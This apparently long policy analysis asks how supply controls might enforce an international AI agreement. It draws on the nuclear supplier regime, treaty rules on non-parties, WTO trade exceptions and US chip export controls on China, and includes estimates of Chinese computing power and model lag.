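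A British ban alone would have achieved little, so Britain asked five countries it believed made inverters, and six more that might, to stop selling them too. It had to approach them separately because the suppliers' group was no longer meeting. It did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because it feared pushing Pakistan toward Moscow. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so the controls came too late to keep it from mastering the technology.

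Khan later used his purchasing network to sell to others. In 2004 he admitted running a smuggling ring that had supplied at least three nations with centrifuges, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprint of a New York Times article. CNAS's *7 Things America Can Do to Counter International Nuclear Threats* (2019) recounts that the network became public after Libya gave up its weapons program. The suppliers had failed to keep the technology from Pakistan and then faced a new seller that followed none of their rules. If an AI agreement drove an outsider to develop its own chip industry, that industry could supply other outsiders.

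### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan openly gets its power reactors from China, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When China joined in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province, and had a contract for a second. The other members accepted that it would finish this work, much as the 1992 decision had allowed members to honor existing contracts.

China then built two more reactors at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi, all of which were running by 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. Pakistan does not have full-scope safeguards, and the group has never given it an exemption like India's. China says a cooperation agreement from before 2004 also covers the later reactors. The United States has rejected this, saying China mentioned no further projects when it joined the group.

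China's argument that a general promise of cooperation counts as an existing contract looks weak. It would let a member keep selling indefinitely, while under the 1992 decision members were expected to bring old contracts into line as soon as possible. But Russia had also stretched the rules in 2001, when it shipped fuel to India's Tarapur plant under the safety exception over the objections of nearly all the other members. After the 2008 exemption for India, China could also reply that the United States had changed the rule for its own partner.

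China's reactor sales to Pakistan comply with the NPT, because the IAEA inspects the reactors and Article III.2 requires no more than that. They conflict only with the stricter, non-binding condition that the suppliers adopted in 1992. The other members can complain, but they have no penalty to impose, and China could block a collective decision against it. Leaving China out of the group would not have stopped the sales, and would have freed it from the rest of the guidelines.

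Pakistan needed only one willing supplier to obtain reactors, although it had to accept that supplier's prices and designs. A chip agreement would have the same weakness if one chip-making state had a strategic partner outside the agreement. Item-by-item safeguards, an idea that also appears in recent chip deals, would at least let inspectors see what the partner did with the chips.

### Whether supply controls slow weapons programs

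*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the best-known case against relying on these controls. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was once a real barrier but ceased to be one during the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

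The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and factory tools have improved greatly since then. Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or controlled imports. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

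American officials had worried about this much earlier. A company working for the US Atomic Energy Commission reported that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, even for a fairly undeveloped country. But it also thought such a country would need outside help to build one quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. So controls could still delay a plant even where they could not prevent it.

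Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He thinks they still limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and can also hinder governments that manage research badly. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he names Libya and possibly Iraq as examples. Libya bought centrifuge parts from Khan's network but failed to enrich a useful amount of uranium, so access to equipment was not its only problem.

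The argument depends on the required technology staying the same. A centrifuge good enough for a bomb in 1970 is good enough today, so a country with growing industrial skill eventually becomes able to build one. An outsider that learns to make today's AI chip may still be behind because chips keep improving, unless an agreement caps computation and so fixes the level the outsider has to reach.

Nuclear weapons programs have become slower. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* finds that successful dedicated weapons projects begun before 1970 took an average of about seven years to produce a bomb, and later ones about seventeen. Most of the later projects failed. Supply controls tightened over the same period, which would fit the view in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report for the US Congress, that controls raise costs and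 give other measures more time to work. Hymans mainly blames rulers who interfered with their scientists, a problem he finds more common in the states that tried later. Only three of the later projects succeeded, which is too few for the averages to distinguish between the two explanations.

Larger statistical studies have mostly examined whether states seek nuclear weapons, and provide less evidence on how fast they get them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a review of 13 quantitative studies of the treaty itself. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. States that do not want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so even a clear correlation would not prove that the treaty reduced proliferation.

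A similar problem can hide a successful threat. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examined countries from 1950 to 2000 along with a data set of American sanctions. It found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons program already under way. But states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. The states that went ahead were the ones with little to lose, so counting only the sanctions imposed makes the policy look like a failure. The most effective threat in Barrett's model of trade bans is likewise one that nobody has to carry out.

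Researchers also disagree about whether selling nuclear technology makes proliferation more likely. According to *Supply to Deny*, recent work finds that many kinds of nuclear assistance make recipients more likely to pursue weapons, but that work overlooks how supply has supported nonproliferation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that the link between civil nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. A civil program gives a state more technical ability, but it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. Suppliers can threaten to cut off a country that runs its power grid on imported fuel, but they have nothing to withdraw from one that has been under embargo for decades, as India had been by 2008.

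## Whether a treaty may lawfully burden states that never joined

India never joined the NPT, yet the nuclear suppliers' rules shut it out of most of the world nuclear market for decades. That seems to conflict with the principle that an agreement binds only the states that accept it. Lawyers call this principle *pacta tertiis*, after a Roman maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties.

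Articles 34 to 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contain the modern version of the rule. A treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outside state takes on a duty only if the parties intend to create it and the state accepts it expressly and in writing. Consent to a right is presumed unless the state indicates otherwise. Once an outside state has accepted a duty, the parties normally need its agreement to change that duty.

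A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty by becoming customary law, which forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Franckx (2000) notes in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions* that, according to most lawyers, a state is exempt from a custom if it persistently objected while the custom was forming. Custom usually takes years to form, so it is unlikely to bind states outside an AI agreement in the agreement's early years.

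### Duties and burdens

Suppose an AI treaty contained one clause forbidding every state to train models above a certain size, and another forbidding parties to sell AI chips to non-parties. A non-party that trained a larger model would not breach the treaty, because it never accepted the limit. The ban on sales would bind only the parties. The non-party would lose its supply of chips, but general international law never gave it a right to buy them.

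The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed in 1986 that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. This exception matters because most states have promised in trade treaties not to cut off trade with each other. Vidigal and Donoghue (2025) discuss the 1986 case in *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality*.

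A non-party that accepts a condition of supply takes on a duty by consent. A government that signs an end-use certificate, or opens a reactor to inspectors in return for fuel, has agreed to those terms even if it dislikes them.

### Waste and fish

The Basel Convention of 1989, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, has a very broad ban on trade with non-parties. Under Article 4(5), parties may not permit exports of the waste it covers to non-parties or imports from them. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a note by the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, explains that without the ban, parties could avoid the treaty's rules by shipping waste to states outside it. The ban burdens a non-party that earned money from foreign waste, because it loses that business. It places no duty on the non-party, which remains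 free to handle its own waste as it likes.

Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements between a party and a non-party if their terms are at least as environmentally sound as the treaty's. The United States, which never ratified the treaty, trades waste with Canada and some other parties under such agreements.

De Anzizu considers this exception weak because the treaty's secretariat has no control over such arrangements. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had a similar problem. Its parties may accept a non-party's permits if they are comparable to the treaty's own, and wildlife traders used this rule to pass off banned goods as legal. In 1994 the parties decided to accept such permits only from non-parties that had told the secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible. An AI agreement that accepted a non-party's safeguards would also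 need somebody to check them.

The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* comes closer to imposing a duty on outsiders. It covers fish that move between coastal waters and the high seas, where regional organizations set the fishing rules. Under Article 8(4), only states that belong to the relevant organization, or agree to apply its rules, "shall have access" to the fish. Article 17(2) forbids other states from authorizing their ships to catch these fish. All states have a right to fish on the high seas, so these provisions, unlike a refusal to sell, restrict access to something the members do not own.

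Franckx nevertheless concludes that the agreement does not violate *pacta tertiis*. A state that is a party to the agreement but does not belong to a regional organization accepted the restriction when it ratified. States that have not joined the agreement keep their existing rights and duties. The agreement lets parties board and inspect each other's fishing ships, but not those of non-parties. On the high seas, non-parties' ships remain under their own governments' authority, with narrow exceptions such as piracy.

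The parties to an AI agreement could likewise refuse to sell chips to a non-party, but they could not send inspectors into its data centers without its consent or abolish its right to train large models.

The fishing agreement also deals with Taiwan more deliberately than the ozone and chemical weapons treaties do. Members of the regional organizations must ask "fishing entities", a term that covers Taiwan, to cooperate with those organizations. An AI agreement could use similar language to include Taiwan's chip industry without calling Taiwan a state.

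### When economic pressure becomes coercion

If a government joins a treaty only because it cannot otherwise buy chips, it might argue that its consent was not free. Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. During the negotiations in the late 1960s, a group of developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. The conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but left it out of Article 52. A state that joined an AI agreement to get chips would therefore have little chance of escaping it on this ground.

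The ICJ considered economic pressure in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and then imposed a general trade embargo. The court held that states may not use coercion to intervene in matters another state is entitled to decide for itself, but it did not find that these economic measures broke that rule. It did find that the embargo violated the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce, though the sugar cut alone would not have defeated the treaty's purpose.

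Vidigal and Donoghue argue that trade law should place some limit on coercion. If a government only had to treat domestic and foreign producers equally, a country with a large market could dictate its partners' policies in every field. They think a party to a trade agreement surely cannot make all trade with another party depend on a policy it favors. But where the product or the way it is made contributes to the harm, they think the charge of coercion is misplaced.

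On this view, withholding AI chips from a state that rejects AI limits is much easier to defend than withholding food or machinery. This creates a difficulty for Barrett's tipping model, in which a broader threat to trade brings in more states, because broadening the ban also weakens its legal defense.

### What a non-party keeps under trade law

Most states that might stay outside an AI agreement belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Joining an AI agreement would not release its parties from their GATT obligations to a WTO member outside it. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if two states share an older treaty and only one of them joins a newer treaty on the same subject, the older treaty still governs relations between them. The parties could give up their GATT rights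 against each other, but they could not give up the non-party's rights against them.

GATT's Article XI forbids bans and quotas on both imports and exports, though it allows tariffs and taxes. Article I requires members to give every other member the best treatment they give any country. A ban on chip sales that applied only to non-parties would appear to break both rules, so the parties would have to rely on one of GATT's exceptions. A non-party outside the WTO, such as North Korea, could not complain under these rules.

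### Shrimp, palm oil and plastics

Article XX of GATT sets out general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

GATT panels once thought that these exceptions could not justify using trade restrictions to change another country's policies. In 1991 a panel rejected an American ban on Mexican tuna, which the United States had imposed because the fishing methods killed too many dolphins. The panel feared that if the exceptions covered such bans, GATT would protect trade only between countries with identical rules.

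In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, took a different view and held that a country may, in principle, make access to its market depend on an exporting country's policies. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require turtle excluder devices, which let sea turtles escape from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had complained. The Appellate Body also found that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because they migrate through American waters.

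The United States still lost because of how it had applied the ban. American officials accepted only programs essentially the same as their own, without considering whether other measures might suit local conditions. They even turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The United States had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas, but offered the complainants talks only after the ban had taken effect.

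The United States then agreed to accept programs "comparable in effectiveness" to its own and negotiated with the countries affected. Malaysia challenged the ban again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it.

By this standard, a ban on trade with non-parties is easier to defend if it exempts those that meet the same requirements as parties. The Montreal Protocol's ban is therefore easier to defend than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which has no such exemption. Restrictions in an AI agreement would also be easier to defend if non-parties could buy chips once they had accepted equivalent safeguards.

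Two panel rulings, in 2024 and 2025, made it easier for a government to show a connection to harm abroad. Malaysia and Indonesia had challenged EU rules that excluded palm oil from renewable fuel targets because growing it contributes to deforestation. The panels found that the EU had a sufficient connection to the resulting emissions because climate change is global. Governments could make the same argument about AI risks that cross borders, but they would still have to show that a trade ban was necessary to protect life or health, which is harder when the worst harms have not yet happened.

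Broad support for a treaty may also help justify its restrictions on non-parties. The EU has argued at the WTO that measures negotiated by consensus among many countries should be an effective guarantee against discrimination. No WTO panel has ruled on a treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, so this argument remains untested.

The same issue has come up in negotiations on a treaty to end plastic pollution. In 2023 the EU, Norway, Ecuador, the Cook Islands and others proposed rules on trade with non-parties. According to de Anzizu, WTO law allows such rules as long as they mirror the rules for trade among parties. But de Anzizu also suggests considering a ban on all imports of treaty-covered plastics from non-parties. If the parties could still trade those plastics with each other, the ban would not mirror their own rules and could be discriminatory.

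TESS, a Geneva-based forum on trade and the environment, listed unjustified discrimination and disguised protectionism among the main trade concerns in a briefing for the August 2025 talks. The talks ended without a treaty.

Even a lawful restriction can cause losses that a trading partner did not expect when it agreed to a trade deal. The 2024 text of the EU's agreement with Mercosur, a group of South American countries, lets a party bring a dispute over a lawful measure that substantially reduces its benefits under the agreement. Vidigal and Donoghue see this as a possible compromise, but doubt that adjudicators and the public will readily accept compensation for lawful measures. States that restrict chip exports could offer similar terms to neutral countries they do not want to alienate.

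### The security exception

Under Article XXI of GATT, a member may take any action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reproduce the text in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. It covers:

- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
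- war or another "emergency in international relations"

The United States relied on this exception for its 1985 embargo against Nicaragua, as Kennedy (1994) notes in *Reforming U.S. Trade Policy to Protect the Global Environment*. But no panel interpreted it until 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that only it could judge its own security needs, and that the panel therefore had no power to review the measures.

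The panel disagreed and decided that whether an emergency exists is an objective fact that a panel can check. The term covers armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state, but not ordinary political or economic disagreements. Once an emergency exists, a government has wide discretion over its response, provided that it acts in good faith and the measures could plausibly protect its essential security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly become an emergency.

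Governments still lost some later cases. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found that the emergency did not justify its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum, finding that global overproduction of steel was not a grave enough emergency. The United States rejected those rulings and maintains that each country alone may judge its own security.

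Refusing to sell chips to a rival power would be fairly easy to defend during a serious international crisis, or if the chips were likely to supply its armed forces. It would be harder to defend against a peaceful compute haven, the kind of outsider a chip ban is most likely to stop. To justify a ban on such a country, the parties would probably need the general exceptions, so the ban would have to treat countries with equivalent safeguards equally.

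### China's complaint about the chip controls

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, two months after they began. Its commerce ministry said the case was necessary to "defend our legitimate interests", according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. China claimed that the controls violated GATT's provisions on export restrictions, equal treatment, and the publication and administration of trade rules, as well as agreements on investment, patents and services.

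The case has made little progress since. In January 2026, the US Trade Representative's page for the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still listed it as pending. The latest entries were US replies in February 2023 to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations, the talks that come before a panel.

China may have little to gain from a ruling. Weiler and colleagues show that in the Russian transit case, China urged the panel to respect each government's "sole discretion" over its security interests, subject to good faith. A strict ruling against the United States could also limit China's own export controls.

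Enforcement would be difficult too. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel report in another case brought by China, about tax credits, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). For now, a state outside the treaty may have a reasonable complaint under trade law, but it cannot rely on trade law to obtain chips.

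### Services rules for rented computing

Renting out computing power is a service, so the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies to it instead of GATT. GATS mainly protects foreign companies that sell services, not foreign customers who want to buy them, and it has no general ban on export restrictions. A party that forbids its own cloud companies from serving customers in a non-party therefore seems to run little legal risk. China's chip complaint includes a GATS claim, but only under Article VI, which covers domestic regulation.

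The risk is greater if a party forbids its companies to rent computing power from a compute haven, because a party that has promised to open its market for computer services may have to let the haven's cloud providers sell there.

GATS has its own security exception, which covers emergencies and services that supply a military establishment. A government that relies on it must keep the WTO's services council informed as fully as possible.

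### Rules for companies abroad

American export controls can forbid a foreign company from selling a foreign-made chip to China if the company used American technology to make it. Whether a state may regulate what foreigners do abroad is a question of jurisdiction, separate from trade law.

In the classic *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor ruled that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but may apply its law at home to acts committed abroad unless a specific rule forbids this. A French ship, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, and Turkey arrested and convicted a French officer when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. By the court's reasoning, American officials could not raid a chip factory in Taiwan, but the United States could fine the factory's owner in an American court or cut the owner off from American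 technology.

Many governments think the law requires a closer connection, such as the company's nationality or a direct threat to the regulating state. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and the United States withdrew the measures within months. No international court has ruled on the chip controls, so both positions remain arguable.

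An agreement among the supplier states would remove much of this problem. The Netherlands could control exports of ASML's machines under Dutch law, and Taiwan could control exports of TSMC's chips under its own. The problem would remain when a company in a non-party state resold chips it had already bought. Suppliers could reduce it by requiring buyers to make a promise about resale, as nuclear suppliers do, so that the buyer would have consented to the restriction.

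### A decision of the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that have not joined a particular treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order measures against a threat to international peace. All UN members agreed to carry out its decisions when they joined the UN, so these duties are consistent with *pacta tertiis*, the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

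The Council used this power in April 2004, soon after A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network was exposed. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. These duties apply to India and Pakistan although neither has joined the NPT. India objected that the Council was taking on the power to legislate for the world. But the resolution was much easier to accept because it did not require any state to give up its own weapons or join a treaty.

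A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large data centers and control chip exports. It would largely settle the trade law problem, because duties under the UN Charter take priority over duties under other treaties. Both GATT and GATS also exempt measures that carry out Charter duties to maintain peace.

Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If the United States and China agreed, and none of the other three objected, the Council could order a small compute haven to close. The Council could not impose limits on the United States or China against that country's will.

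## US chip controls on China: a test against a major power

The Security Council cannot limit China's AI without China's agreement, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold it back by restricting the supply of AI chips. These controls are the largest attempt so far to restrain a major power's AI by restricting supply, though they do not enforce a treaty. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, both military and civilian, within a wider economic and military contest.

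The controls therefore test whether denying chips works, but they provide little evidence about whether China would limit its AI in return for access, because the United States has never offered to lift them on those terms. The United States also continues to develop AI as fast as it can, which gives China more reason to smuggle chips and build its own chip industry than it would have under an agreement that bound both countries.

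### Thresholds, machines and foreign factories

BIS restricts chips mainly based on their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992. The October 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

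However, the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed this connection and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800, with their full computing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added limits on performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon), so that buyers could not get around the rule with many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to stay just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was poor for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running finished models.

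A ban on chips alone would give China a strong reason to make its own, so BIS also restricted chipmaking machines. The Montreal Protocol had only discouraged exports of technology for making the substances it controlled. American companies make many of the necessary tools, but the lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019. After talks with the United States, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for advanced models of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese chipmakers had almost a year between the American and Dutch rules to stock up on DUV machines, which they still use.

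The United States can restrict foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory uses American machines and software. If the chip is above the performance limits, the rule treats it like an American export, and the factory needs a license from BIS to send it to China. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. BIS used an earlier version against Huawei in 2020. The version for AI chips now applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the controls in November 2026.

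But a factory may not know who its customer really is. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025, BIS told chipmakers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved or authorized company designed it. The November 2026 rule left chipmakers fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

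### Changing policy on Nvidia's chips

The United States has moved the line between permitted and restricted chips several times, and not always in the same direction.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | allowed until October 2023 |
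| H20 | 2,368 | allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | approved in principle in December 2025, then licensed case by case |

China had bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the United States required licenses for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States reversed the requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

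On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for China. The chip has the same total processing performance as the H100, which the United States had restricted three years earlier, and more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

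In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers. The American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

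Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and had left further sales out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the third-quarter sales would be about 80,000 chips.

BIS meanwhile tightened other parts of the controls. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden presidency. Some companies then acted as if foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could buy advanced chips without a license. On 31 May 2026 BIS announced that these subsidiaries needed a license and had needed one since November 2023. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether their policy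 had left a loophole open for about a year.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Most sales to American companies in those countries are exempt. The rule also limits how much computing power data centers can rent to Chinese companies.

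A company planning a data center has to guess what it will be able to buy in two or three years. After four years of reversals in US policy, a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on American permission, and its government has discouraged it from doing so. Similar uncertainty would weaken an AI agreement that offered chips as a reward for compliance.

### China's share of computing power

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By another Epoch AI estimate, which counts ownership and leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies did. Their share had fallen over time.

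Smuggling explains much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Added to the 5 percent that Chinese companies owned legally, it brings China's share to about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent in the estimate based on trade data. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Belfield's judgment from the same year that smuggling was fairly small is clearly out of date.

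None of these figures shows what China's share would have been without the controls. For a rough comparison, Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. If China would otherwise have kept a share of around 20 percent, the controls may have halved it. But American companies have greatly increased their spending since then, which would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

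China also has fewer very large sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Horinger may still be large enough to matter under an agreement that capped training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Huawei's chips achieved 30 percent of their theoretical speed, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on AI models to that level. The seven-week estimate also assumes that Huawei's chips would work reliably throughout a long training run, which is uncertain.

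### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Their total computing power will equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has responded by designing one of its new chips around slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that its 2026 chips use memory from the following sources:

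| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

So about a third of the chips still depend on foreign memory. The slower memory is adequate for processing a user's request but less suitable for generating an answer.

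Fabrication is the other limit. Without EUV machines, SMIC must expose each layer of a chip several times with DUV light, which is slower and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, but this takes more power and better software.

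If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would remain at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to the same study. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply would raise the figure to only 11 percent.

The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, compared with about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's output would be approaching Nvidia's 2026 level. Controls that seem secure in 2028 could therefore be much weaker by 2030.

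*Escape Velocity*, from the industry analysts at Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2028. The two forecasts may conflict less than they seem to, because a country can become independent of foreign suppliers while its products are still inferior, and that independence could be enough for a country that refuses to join an agreement.

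### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's share of chips would suggest. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

More recent estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

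In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one test of website coding. The test covered only that skill, so Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature in treating the result as the end of the American lead. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

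Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 percent score gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's annual AI Index. This is compatible with a lag of seven or eight months, because a few points on a test can take months to gain.

The computing power behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. If nothing else affected a model's ability, a seven-month lag would mean Chinese developers trained with a little less than half as much computing power as American ones. But the United States has about seven times as much in total, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways. They can devote more of their chips to training, rent chips abroad and find more efficient methods. While others are ahead, they can also copy proven methods and use distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger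 one.

The shortage may matter more after training, because serving millions of customers takes many chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and weaker demand could also explain the gap, so it is only suggestive evidence that the chip shortage limits their revenue.

### Slowed down or pushed to build

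McGuire and other supporters argue that the controls have slowed China and that the United States should keep them. The evidence from chip production supports them. Huawei lacks the memory and machines that the controls restrict, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

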